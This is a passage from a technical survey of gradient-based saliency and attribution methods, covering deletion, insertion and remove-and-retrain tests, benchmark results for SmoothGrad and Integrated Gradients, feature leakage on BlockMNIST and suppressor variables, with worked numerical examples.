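The study also compared the main directions of variation in natural images, enough to cover 90% of the variance, with the same number of main directions in the accepted inputs. For ordinary networks the match was no better than chance, and for the most robust ones it was only slightly better. As robustness increased, the spatial frequencies of the accepted inputs moved towards those of natural images but did not reach them. People could recognise the class in only a few samples, which came from the most robust networks and the classes with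 the fewest directions.

These measurements limit the claim that robust networks see as people do. They don't contradict the evidence that robust gradients are legible, because the measurements describe sets of inputs, not gradients. For example, the gradient of the model x₁ + 0·x₂ points exactly along data that vary only in x₁. But if both inputs range from 0 to 1, the inputs with a score above 0.9 vary mostly in x₂. Similarly, the gradient at a photograph can be well aligned with natural images even when the set of inputs the network accepts is not.

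### A clean gradient from a different network

Gong and colleagues argue that adversarial training has an advantage over sparsifying a map afterwards because it loses no fidelity to the plain gradient. That is correct for the retrained network, but there are good reasons to think this network uses different features from the one with the noisy map.

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a case where a classifier must give up some accuracy to resist attack. The label y is 1 or −1. One feature equals the label 95% of the time, and each of 10,000 others is the label times 0.04 plus random noise with standard deviation 1. Each weak feature is nearly useless alone, but their average is the label times 0.04 plus noise with standard deviation 0.01, so its sign gives the right label more than 99.99% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.08 can reverse the sign of the average, which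 makes the same classifier almost always wrong. A shift of 0.08 cannot turn 1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

The accurate classifier's gradient is spread evenly over 10,000 inputs, while the robust classifier's has a single nonzero entry. Each gradient describes its own classifier exactly. The robust classifier's gradient is much cleaner, but using it to explain the accurate classifier would pick out the one feature that classifier doesn't use. The clean gradient also gives an incomplete account of the data, because the weak features together predict the label better than the strong one does. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with 99% accuracy on this task is right at most 19% of the time under attack, so more data would not remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness.

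Real networks show a milder version of this. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that SmoothGrad maps of adversarially trained networks were sparser and followed the outlines of objects. To test whether these networks relied more on shape, they repainted test images in other styles, which destroys most of the texture but keeps the overall shape. An ordinary ResNet-18 still recognised 7% of the Tiny ImageNet images it had classified correctly before repainting, and an adversarially trained one recognised 21% of the images it had classified correctly.

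The adversarially trained network was less accurate on the original pictures, 62% against 72%, so Zhang and Zhu also stopped an ordinary network's training early, at about 60% accuracy. That network also recognised only 7% of the repainted pictures, which rules out lower accuracy as the cause. Networks trained against a crude one-step attack recognised up to 20%, although a stronger attack defeated them almost completely, so the change in features evidently doesn't require robustness to stronger attacks. In the toy models of superposition, adversarial training likewise removed features that the ordinary model had kept.

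These objections don't apply to someone who can choose which network to deploy. They can deploy the robust one, accept its lower accuracy, and read its gradient as an exact account of how it responds to very small changes. For a network already in use, the gradient of a retrained copy is at most a hypothesis about the original. Srinivas and Fleuret's pixel-deletion test suggests that such a hypothesis can be useful, but they had to delete the pixels and run the ordinary network to find out.

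## Tests that remove or restore the highlighted features

If a saliency map ranks pixels by how much a classifier relies on them, removing the top-ranked pixels should lower the predicted class's probability most. The *deletion* test replaces pixels with a neutral value such as grey, in order of rank, and records this probability as pixels are removed. The *insertion* test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. Each test's score is the area under its probability curve, so a good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

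This example computes the curve for images with four pixels. Pixels 1 and 2 both equal the label, which is 1 or −1, and pixels 3 and 4 are random. The classifier gives label 1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^−(3x₁ + x₂)). Removing a pixel means setting its value to 0. The first two rows show the classifier's probability of label 1 for an image with that label. The last two show the accuracy of a new classifier trained on images with the same pixels removed.

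| Pixels removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, order 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability, order 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Retrained accuracy, order 1, 2, 3, 4 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Retrained accuracy, order 4, 3, 2, 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

With straight lines between the points, the deletion score is 0.62 for the correct order and 0.91 for the reverse. Inserting pixels in the correct order produces the same images as deleting them in the reverse order, but in the opposite sequence, so the insertion score for the correct order is also 0.91. Deletion tests whether removing the top pixels removes the evidence, and insertion tests whether the top pixels are enough by themselves.

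Both scores depend only on how the map ranks the pixels. A map with values (4, 3, 2, 1) gets the same scores as one with values (1.03, 1.02, 1.01, 1), although the second treats the four pixels as almost equally important.

### Retraining on the damaged images

A classifier may fail on an image with pixels removed only because its training data contained no such images. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed *remove and retrain* (ROAR) to separate this effect from a real loss of information. ROAR replaces the top-ranked pixels of every training and test image with the mean colour, then trains a new network from scratch and measures its accuracy, with lower accuracy indicating a better ranking.

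ROAR addresses a large problem. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but retrained networks still reached 63.5%. They also made artificial data with 4 informative features out of 16 and tested the worst possible ranking, which removed the uninformative features first. The original model's accuracy soon fell, which made this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until the uninformative 75% of the features were gone and informative ones were being removed.

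A drawback of ROAR is that it tests a retrained model instead of the original. In the table, removing pixel 1 leaves the retrained accuracy at 100%, because the new classifier can predict the label from pixel 2. If the original classifier had used only pixel 1, a correct map would rank pixel 1 first and the other three equally. If the tie-break then put pixel 2 last, the retrained accuracy would stay at 100% until that pixel was removed, as it does for the reversed ranking.

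Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant features and recommend removing different fractions of the pixels, since a sudden drop in accuracy can reveal a redundant set. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of the dataset, more than those of a particular model. ROAR therefore comes closer to testing whether an attribution captures the relation between features and labels in the data than to testing its other possible targets.

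### ROAR's verdict on SmoothGrad

In ROAR tests on three photo datasets, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad mostly did no better than a random ranking, and SmoothGrad often did worse than plain gradients. VarGrad and the version of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients did far better. The table gives accuracy after retraining on Birdsnap (bird species) and Food-101 (dishes). Networks trained on the unaltered images reached 66.7% on Birdsnap and 84.5% on Food-101.

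| Ranking | Birdsnap, top 90% removed | Birdsnap, only top 10% kept | Food-101, top 90% removed | Food-101, only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.1% | 37.2% | 68.4% | 68.1% |
| Gradient | 56.1% | 57.5% | 78.4% | 78.8% |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0% | 64.6% | 83.1% | 83.3% |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 12.4% | 55.3% | 8.3% | 73.1% |
| VarGrad | 9.2% | 55.0% | 15.7% | 74.2% |

The columns for kept pixels come from a companion test, which Hooker and colleagues considered less useful because it separated the methods less, but they help explain the SmoothGrad result. On Birdsnap, a network trained on only the top tenth of pixels in SmoothGrad's ranking reached 64.6% accuracy, and one trained on only the bottom tenth reached 65.0%. Either tenth therefore contains nearly all the information a network needs to recognise the bird.

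This is what one would expect from a ranking that keeps the signs of the derivatives. Pixels with strongly negative derivatives probably lie on the bird just as the strongly positive ones do, but they rank last, so removing the top 90% leaves them in place. DiffROAR, a later test, compares the two ends of a ranking directly. Saliency maps usually show the absolute value of the averaged gradient, and the published results don't include that version, so the "worse than random" finding doesn't apply to SmoothGrad as people normally see it.

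Discarding signs explains only part of the improvement. Squaring the plain gradient also discards its sign, but this made it only slightly better than random. The large gains came from averaging squared gradients. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the pixels removed using squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad tended to cover whole objects, while those removed using the other methods were scattered. They left the reason to future work.

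### A preference for blurry maps

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, offer a reason that has little to do with the model. Scattered gaps are easier to fill in from neighbouring pixels than one large hole. When they removed half the pixels from bird photographs at random, retrained accuracy was 71.0% if the missing pixels were scattered and 28.2% if they formed a single rectangle. With 90% removed, it was 62.0% and 5.3%.

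They then blurred the maps from various attribution methods with a Gaussian filter one pixel wide. A blurred map can't contain more information about the model than the original, since the filter has no access to the model. Yet blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons across datasets, methods and removal levels. Before blurring, the graininess of the maps, measured by total variation, accounted for 82% to 95% of the variance in ROAR accuracy between methods.

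A two-pixel example from the same paper shows how a map can score better on ROAR by ignoring the model. The label equals pixel 1, and pixel 2 is random. Some models use pixel 1, while poor models use pixel 2. A correct map gives the top rank to the pixel the model uses, so for the poor models ROAR removes pixel 2, and accuracy after retraining stays at 100%. A map that always ranks pixel 1 first scores better, because removing pixel 1 lowers the accuracy to 50% for every model.

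*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already found a similar effect. Its attribution method did slightly worse on ROAR than two methods with smoother maps, and smoothing its maps removed the difference.

Another weakness is that the retrained network can pick up cues from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. If a map always highlights the outline of a bird, the missing pixels form the shape of a bird. A variant called ROAD (remove and debias) removes pixels differently to reduce such leaks. The preference for blur remains, since blurring improved the ROAD result in 78 of 81 comparisons.

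Blurring a map adds the assumption that evidence comes in patches. It can be legitimate, since regularizers are supposed to add assumptions of this kind. The assumption is often true for photographs, so a blurred map may locate the evidence in the data better, but we learn nothing new about the model from this improvement. The random rectangle also shows that a map can benefit from the shape of its patches even when their location is arbitrary.

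### Tuning a filter by the score that judges it

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) turned blurring into a method called FORGrad. They found that gradient-based maps have more fine-grained variation than maps from methods that only query the model's outputs. They traced much of this variation to max-pooling and striding, which convolutional networks use to shrink their feature maps. A max-pooling unit that takes the largest of four values passes the whole gradient back to that value and none to the other three, which leaves a checkerboard pattern when repeated over the image. Average-pooling would give each of the four values a quarter of the gradient.

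An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar checkerboard pattern, so the pattern doesn't depend on what the network has learned. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling clearly reduced it. The architecture is therefore another source of graininess, besides overlapping features and irrelevant features that pass through the ReLUs.

FORGrad removes all spatial frequencies above a cut-off from the gradient before computing the map. Muzellec and colleagues argue that this loses little, because the filtered gradient predicts changes in the model's output almost as well as the full one. Their argument applies to changes of a certain size and kind. For an infinitesimal change to a single pixel, the checkerboard is correct, because a value that isn't the largest of the four being pooled has no effect on the pooling unit's output.

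The best cut-off differs between architectures and between attribution methods. It was chosen by trying a range of cut-offs on 1,280 images and keeping the one with the highest "faithfulness", the insertion score minus the deletion score. The reported results come from a different set of 1,280 images. The table shows the effect for ResNet-50. μFidelity is the correlation between the importance of randomly chosen sets of pixels and the drop in the score when those pixels are removed. Instability is how much the map changes when noise is added to the image.

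| Method | Insertion minus deletion | μFidelity | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.18 → 0.28 | 0.40 → 0.39 | 0.67 → 0.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.45 → 0.44 | 0.22 → 0.21 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.72 → 0.76 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 0.36 → 0.36 | 0.45 → 0.46 | 0.003 → 0.005 |

The filtered gradient beat ordinary SmoothGrad on the first measure and took about a fiftieth of the time. SmoothGrad gained the most from filtering, so blurring across pixels still helps when gradients are already averaged over noisy images.

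However, the gain in the first column is close to guaranteed. One of the candidate cut-offs leaves the gradient unfiltered, so the chosen filter can never score worse than no filter on the tuning images. Testing on new images guards against a cut-off that happens to suit the tuning images, but if the score itself tends to be higher for blurry maps, it will be higher for them on the new images too.

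Scores not used in the tuning are better evidence, and they are mixed. Stability improved for most methods, but μFidelity hardly changed. Muzellec and colleagues attribute this to a bias in μFidelity, since random maps score higher on it when they contain more high frequencies. Insertion and deletion are worth checking for the same bias, given what Song and colleagues found for ROAR.

In the classical theory, the discrepancy principle sets the amount of regularization from the noise level, regardless of how good the answer looks. FORGrad has no noise level to use, so it chooses the filter whose map best predicts the effect of removing pixels in order. This is reasonable if the user wants to know that effect. The tuned score then measures how well the method meets the user's goal, but it isn't evidence that the discarded frequencies were noise.

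### Two verdicts from 2026

Two benchmarks from 2026 seem to give conflicting results for SmoothGrad. In May, *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compared attribution methods on a vision transformer, using 565 ImageNet images with known object outlines. SmoothGrad beat the raw gradient on every measure. The share of the attribution that fell on the object rose from 0.41 to 0.52. In *pixel flipping*, a deletion test in which lower is better, the score over the first 20% of pixels improved from 8.08 to 7.02. The largest change in the attribution map under small input changes fell by more than half. SmoothGrad's noise level was tuned for localization on separate images, so the pixel-flipping improvement did not come from tuning on that test.

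Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) tested six ImageNet networks in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*. SmoothGrad scored well below Integrated Gradients on insertion, with 0.18 against 0.40 on ResNet101. On all six networks, it also did worse on deletion, but its maps overlapped better with the objects' outlines.

The results are compatible because the benchmarks compared different sets of methods. The main comparison in May did not include Integrated Gradients, and the one in November did not include the raw gradient. Muzellec and colleagues tested all three methods on the same network.

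| Measure | Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained accuracy, 90% removed (lower is better) | ResNet-50, Birdsnap | 56.1% | 65.0% | 60.3% | Hooker and colleagues |
| Insertion minus deletion (higher is better) | ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.24 | Muzellec and colleagues |
| Pixel flipping (lower is better) | ViT-B/16 | 8.08 | 7.02 | – | *Playing the Network Backward* |
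| Insertion (higher is better) | ResNet101 | – | 0.18 | 0.40 | Myana and colleagues |
| Overlap with the object (higher is better) | ResNet101 | – | 0.13 | 0.08 | Myana and colleagues |

SmoothGrad improves on the raw gradient in every test except ROAR, which ranked features by signed values. How it compares with Integrated Gradients depends on the measure. Insertion suits Integrated Gradients because that method adds up the changes in the output between an empty image and the full one. SmoothGrad estimates the response to noise around the full image and doesn't use an empty one. The benchmarks also used different noise widths, 20% of the input range in May and 10% in November.

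Myana and colleagues' own method, ERIG, follows the same path as Integrated Gradients. At each step it divides the change in the output among the pixels, giving pixel i a share proportional to exp(gᵢ²/τ), where gᵢ is its derivative and τ is a temperature. With τ = 3, derivatives of 2 and 1 give shares of 73% and 27%, while derivatives of 0.2 and 0.1 give 50.2% and 49.8%. Shares proportional to the squared derivatives would be 80% and 20% in both cases. Small gradients, which are more likely to be noise, therefore have almost no influence on the shares.

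Averaged over eleven networks and two datasets, ERIG was 47 times as stable as the next-best method. On insertion, deletion and a related score, it led by an average of only 0.44% on ImageNet and trailed by 0.40% on photographs of pets. Myana and colleagues say the contrast arises because these scores depend only on rank, so noise that leaves the ranking unchanged does not affect them.

Part of ERIG's stability gain may come from the small numbers in its maps. Two of the three stability measures, as the paper defines them, use the absolute change in the map, so a method with smaller numbers gets a better score. ERIG's shares are positive and add up to 1. If they are nearly equal, an output change of 1 spread over 224 × 224 positions gives a map with a length of 0.0045. ERIG beat the next-best method by a factor of 31 to 200, depending on the network, on the largest absolute change, but by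 a factor of 1.4 to 13 on the measure that divides by the length of the map.

Nearly uniform maps get better scores even on the relative measure, because their large constant part barely changes. The rank-based scores don't reflect this uniformity, as the map (1.03, 1.02, 1.01, 1) showed. ERIG's maps overlap better with object outlines, and because that overlap does depend on magnitudes, the result suggests that the maps are far from featureless. Still, raising τ far enough would make any map uniform and perfectly stable, and the researchers chose τ = 3 after a sweep that used the same kinds of score they report.

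### Removing parts of language models

Researchers who study language models often attribute an output to the model's internal components instead of its inputs. In a transformer, these components include *attention heads*, which move information between words, and *MLP blocks*, which process each word's representation separately. These attributions can also use either a gradient at one point or an averaged gradient, and removing components is a direct way to compare the two.

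In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) run a model on two similar prompts with different correct answers. They replace a component's value h in the first run with its value h′ from the second and see how the answer changes. The single-point estimate of this effect is (h − h′) times the derivative at h. Integrated Gradients replaces that derivative with its average along the path from h′ to h.

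For the function 1 − ReLU(1 − h) from the first section, with h = 2 and h′ = 0, the single-point estimate is 0, while the averaged estimate is 1, which matches the actual effect. The averaged estimate is always exact for a single component, but it may not be for many, because the path changes all of them together.

Arora and colleagues tested the resulting rankings by keeping the top-ranked components and swapping the others. The methods that did well, including a randomly sampled version of Integrated Gradients and direct swaps of one component at a time, produced similar rankings. The gradient methods that did poorly ranked the attention heads much as these methods did, but ranked the MLP blocks differently.

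The results here also depended on the scoring. The benchmark's standard score gives large sets of components so much weight that a random ranking scores about 0.25. On a score that favors small sets, Integrated Gradients scored close to or slightly above Arora and colleagues' new method, depending on the type of component. The new method learns its ranking by training on the swaps themselves, so its first place on the standard score, 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up, has the same interpretation as FORGrad's gains, namely that the ranking is the best found so far for this particular intervention.

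Gradient size can also be a poor predictor of the effect of ablation. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained small four-layer transformers to reverse or sort lists of numbers. For each of 20 components, Ye measured the size of the gradient with respect to the component's weights and the accuracy lost when the component was disabled. The rank correlation between the two measures averaged 0.72 for reversing but only 0.27 for sorting, where it ranged from −0.18 to 0.64 over ten training runs.

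Ye concludes that gradients overrate some components in the early layers. In the sorting models, disabling one of these lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, but disabling them together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes this as 14 times what the individual results predict, but 14 is the ratio to the average drop for one component. If there were two components, adding their individual drops would predict a drop of 6.2 points, and the actual drop would be about 7 times that.

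Either way, the components can substitute for each other, as pixel 2 did for pixel 1, so ablation is a questionable test of their importance. Each one looks dispensable when disabled alone, even though the gradient ranks it highly and the network needs the group as a whole. The single ablations underestimated the components' importance at least as much as the gradient overestimated it.

The choice of quantity to differentiate can matter more than the method of differentiating it. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) studied which attention heads help a model choose the right pronoun when they attend to a particular word. Forcing each head to attend to that word takes thousands of runs, so they used gradients with respect to the attention scores to predict the outcome. For a 1.7-billion-parameter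 model, the predictions had an average precision of 0.005 (1 is perfect) when they differentiated the correct word's log-probability, and 0.54 when they differentiated a loss that compares the correct word with the wrong alternatives.

The comparison presumably helps because anything that raises both words' scores equally cancels out, as in the difference between two logits. Since 0.54 is still far from perfect, Maka and colleagues use the gradient only to shortlist heads, which they then test directly. This saves more than 96% of the computation.

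### What it means to remove a patch

Image tests usually remove a pixel by painting over it, and the color used can change the result. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) examined this with a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. They did not include raw input gradients or SmoothGrad in their comparison, but the problem is common to all deletion tests. They removed patches by filling them with black, white or the darkest shade in the scan, or by *attention masking*, which excludes the patch from the transformer's computation. The table gives deletion scores, where lower is better, for removing patches in random order and for three methods that use gradients inside the network.

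| Removal | Random order | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With black patches, all the methods scored about the same as the random order, and HiResCAM slightly worse. With attention masking, the same maps were clearly better than random, so the black-patch test alone could have suggested that the maps were worthless. The black and white values lay outside the range of the test scans, so a few such patches probably disrupted the model wherever they were. Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the most principled of the four ways to remove patches.

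The order of the best two methods also varied. Grad-CAM scored higher on insertion, and Gradient Attention Rollout scored higher when only the first 30% of the removals counted, but these differences were smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

Scores also depend on whether a map explains one class or the prediction in general. Maps built from attention alone can't explain a specific class, so for a fair comparison the researchers averaged the other methods' maps over all three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion score then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 of a random order, so most of its advantage over a random order had come from explaining a specific class.

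Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout scored nearly the same under attention masking, but they highlighted noticeably different regions on scans without a lesion.

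## Tests where the right answer is known

Removal tests have no correct map to compare against, so their results depend on how the experimenter removes pixels and measures the effect. In some artificial settings, researchers know part of the right answer in advance because they have erased what the network learned or chosen which inputs carry information about the label.

### Scrambling the weights or the labels

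If a saliency map stays the same when random weights replace a network's learned ones, it can't describe what the network learned. Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed as more layers became random.

The same paper trained networks on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. A method that produces the same maps for these networks as for properly trained ones can't be explaining how images relate to labels. The maps from plain gradients and SmoothGrad changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation still gave most of the digit a positive score, and the digit remained clearly visible in the Integrated Gradients maps.

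Even a gradient that passes such a test can trace the edges in an image without the network having learned anything. Suppose a network applies one random 3×3 filter across the image, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. The derivative for a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active ReLUs. In an evenly lit area, the nine ReLUs around each pixel are all on or all off, so every pixel gets the same derivative. Near an edge, some are on and others off, so the derivative changes.

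Passing these checks is only a minimum requirement. A map that ranked the pixels in reverse order of their derivatives would change just as much when the weights became random, so it would pass too.

The outcome also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version. One likely reason for the difference is that an ordinary photograph often has a single main object, so a map that only traces strong edges will fall on that object whatever the network has learned.

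### DiffROAR on ordinary and robust networks

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* tested a stronger claim, that pixels with large derivatives matter more for the prediction than pixels with small ones. To compute its measure, *DiffROAR*, the researchers rank the pixels in each image by the size of their derivatives, keep the top k%, blank out the rest and train a new network on the result. They then do the same with the bottom k% and subtract the second network's accuracy from the first's. A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the pixels with the smallest derivatives were more useful to the new networks.

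The experiments used small fully connected networks for house numbers and Fashion-MNIST, and ResNets for CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet. After ordinary training, the gradients scored above zero on house numbers but mostly no better than random on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they scored below zero whenever k was less than 40%. The ranking used the gradients' absolute values, so their signs can't explain these failures, though signs may explain SmoothGrad's poor ROAR result.

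Adversarially trained networks scored above zero on all four datasets, and larger attack budgets raised their scores. With k = 20%, three other architectures scored about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points after ordinary training, and about 15 points after adversarial training with a budget of 6/255.

Part of this advantage could come from the shape of the kept region, which can reveal an object's outline, as in ROAR. Filling the gaps with random noise instead of zeros left the CIFAR-10 results unchanged, but noise doesn't completely hide the outline.

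Like ROAR, DiffROAR relies on the assumption that the new networks learn the same features as the original. The researchers cite findings that networks of the same design tend to learn similar features, but they call this assumption the method's major limitation. The assumption fails in the four-pixel example from the previous section. A correct map for a classifier that uses only pixel 1 could score zero, because a new classifier can do just as well with pixel 2.

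Without retraining, the ResNets showed the same pattern as before, but the gradients of the fully connected networks scored above zero after both kinds of training. The researchers consider this version unreliable because the networks were not trained on images with most of their pixels missing. But it tests the original networks, so the poor Fashion-MNIST result may reflect which pixels help a new network more than which pixels the original one used.

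### BlockMNIST and feature leakage

*BlockMNIST* is a dataset built to provide a test with a known answer. Each image stacks two 28 by 28 pixel blocks in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other always contains the same square with two diagonals. Both ordinary and adversarially trained networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and blanking out the block with the square left almost every prediction unchanged.

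The gradients of the ordinary networks nevertheless highlighted both blocks, while those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. The researchers suspected that the gradient highlights the digit in the current image and also the place where digits appear in other images, an effect they call *feature leakage*. In a version with the digit always on top, the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted only the digit, as this explanation predicts. The accuracy of these networks fell to about 55% when the digit was at the bottom, which shows that they had learned to use only the top block.

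SmoothGrad leaked on ordinary BlockMNIST networks at all three smoothing widths tested (0.1, 0.3 and 0.5). Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and two other methods also leaked. One of those two was *occlusion*, which covers a patch of the image and records the change in the score. Its leakage suggests that the score responds to the contents of the uninformative block, even if the response is rarely large enough to change the predicted class.

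In that case, the gradient describes the model accurately. A faint stroke in the block with the square could be the beginning of a digit, so it makes sense for the output of a network trained on digits in that position to respond to it. The researchers acknowledge that this sensitivity seems natural in hindsight, but they object that a user would take the highlighted square for part of the evidence in this image.

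The paper proves that leakage occurs in a simplified dataset. In its smallest version, each input has ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, equals the label, which is 1 or −1, and the other nine are zero. The theorem concerns networks with one infinitely wide layer of ReLUs. If gradient descent converges for such a network, it finds a classifier with the largest possible margin, and the theorem shows that one such classifier has equally large derivatives for the first five inputs and zero derivatives for the last five. On the training data, that classifier is proportional to

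x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅.

The sum always equals the label, so the classifier can predict the label without identifying which of the five numbers contains it. A trained network with 10,000 hidden units also gave the five inputs equal weight.

Adversarial training rules out the plain sum. If an attacker can change each number by 0.35, the sum can change by 1.75, which is enough to reverse its sign. A network trained against such attacks had a gradient that singled out the number containing the label. The researchers couldn't derive its exact form, but they conjecture that it is proportional to the sum over the first five inputs of

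ReLU(3xᵢ − 1) − ReLU(−3xᵢ − 1).

Each term is zero until xᵢ exceeds ⅓ in size, so the four empty positions have zero derivatives. The conjecture is for budgets close to 0.5, but it can't be right there for five positions, because an attacker with a budget of 0.45 can lower the score from 2 to 0.65 − 4 × 0.35 = −0.75. The formula withstands the experiment's budget of 0.35, which lowers the score only to 0.75.

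The formula also shows that the cleaner gradient misses the classifier's strong response to a second signal in an empty position. Suppose x₁ = 1 and the other inputs are zero. Changing x₂ to −1 lowers the score from 2 to 0, but the gradient doesn't reflect this because the score starts to change only after x₂ has moved by ⅓.

*Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) penalises the gradient of log Σ exp(zᵢ), which is the log of the classifier's implicit density up to a constant. It reports less leakage on BlockMNIST than with an ordinary gradient penalty.

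### Suppressor variables

In BlockMNIST, a network could ignore the uninformative block without losing accuracy. Sometimes the best model needs an input that is unrelated to the label. Suppose the aim is to recover a signal s from two measurements,

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d,

where d is a disturbance unrelated to s. The exact solution is s = x₁ − x₂. The second measurement is a *suppressor variable*: it contains no information about s by itself, but the model needs it to cancel the disturbance in x₁.

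The gradient of this solution is (1, −1). It describes the model correctly, because raising x₂ by 1 lowers the output by 1, but it gives x₂, which is unrelated to s, as much weight as x₁, which contains s. SmoothGrad returns the same gradient at every smoothing width, since the gradient is constant. Retraining doesn't help either, because any model that fits the data exactly has the same weights.

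A removal test also rates x₂ as important. If s and d have mean zero and variance 1, setting x₂ to zero changes the output to s + d and raises the mean squared error from 0 to 1. Setting x₁ to zero raises it to 2.

*cc-Shapley* (2026) explains this as *collider bias*, which arises when two unrelated causes influence the same variable. If s and d follow bell curves and we see only that x₁ = 2, the best guess for s is 1. Learning that x₂ = 2 changes that guess to 0. So x₂ helps predict s only when x₁ is also known.

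Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what many explanation methods do in a classification version of this problem. The label y is 1 or −1, x₁ is y plus noise, and x₂ is only noise. The two noises have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best possible classifier uses the sign of

x₁ − (c·s₁/s₂)·x₂.

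With c = 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, x₂ has a weight of −1.01, slightly larger in magnitude than the weight of x₁. In other cases the suppressor's weight can be more than twice as large as that of x₁, so looking only at the top-ranked features does not exclude it.

Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically related to the label. By this definition, x₂ should get a score of zero. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs around one input, all give it a nonzero score whenever c isn't zero. So do pixel flipping and a test that shuffles the values of one feature. The methods that give x₂ a score of zero all use the statistics of the training data, including the correlation between the two features.

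The definition can miss features that matter only in combination. If the label is the sign of s₁·s₂ and the two signals are independent and symmetric around zero, neither signal alone is related to the label. Neither would therefore count as important, although together they determine the label. Wilming and colleagues say that complex, nonlinear cases need a clearer definition.

### What a ridge penalty does to the mechanism

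Regularizing the model during training does change the weights of x₁ and x₂. With a ridge penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the mean squared error, the best weights in the s and d example are

(1 + λ, −1)/(1 + 3λ + λ²).

Adding noise of variance λ to the training inputs gives the same weights.

| λ | Weights of x₁ and x₂ | Output | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
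| 0 | 1, −1 | s | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.84, −0.76 | 0.84s + 0.08d | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.40, −0.20 | 0.40s + 0.20d | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.084, −0.008 | 0.084s + 0.076d | 0.84 |

At λ = 1, the suppressor's weight is half as large as that of x₁, so the gradient points more towards the input that contains the signal. But the model is worse, and its output now contains some of the disturbance. At λ = 10, the gradient looks almost as if the model used only x₁, while the output contains nearly as much of d as of s.

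As with adversarial training, the cleaner gradient belongs to a different model. The penalty discouraged cancellation, so training produced a model that cancels less. This may be the right model if the inputs will be noisy in use, because noise makes x₂ a less reliable record of d. But (0.4, −0.2) is a less accurate explanation of the exact solution than (1, −1).

### Why the signal-manifold theorem gives a different answer

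Srinivas and colleagues' theorem implies that the best possible classifier has zero gradient on distractors. But in Wilming and colleagues' example, the best possible classifier has a nonzero gradient on x₂, which meets the definition of a distractor because it is independent of the label.

The difference arises because the theorem's proof also assumes that the derivative of log p(x | y) with respect to a distractor is the same for every class. In Wilming and colleagues' problem, this derivative differs between the two classes by 2c/(s₁s₂(1 − c²)), which is 7.0 for the values above. The two derivatives are equal only if c = 0, when the noise in x₁ and x₂ is unrelated and there is no shared noise to cancel.

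Suppressors are also a counterexample to Srinivas and colleagues' argument that minimizing squared error in a linear model requires giving zero weight to any input uncorrelated with the label. In the s and d example, forcing the weight of x₂ to zero raises the minimum error from 0 to 0.5.

The proof also has a problem with signals that move, as in BlockMNIST. Srinivas and colleagues allow the distractor to be in a different place in each image. Consider again the five positions of which one contains the label, and add Gaussian noise of variance v to all of them. The log-odds of the best possible classifier are then

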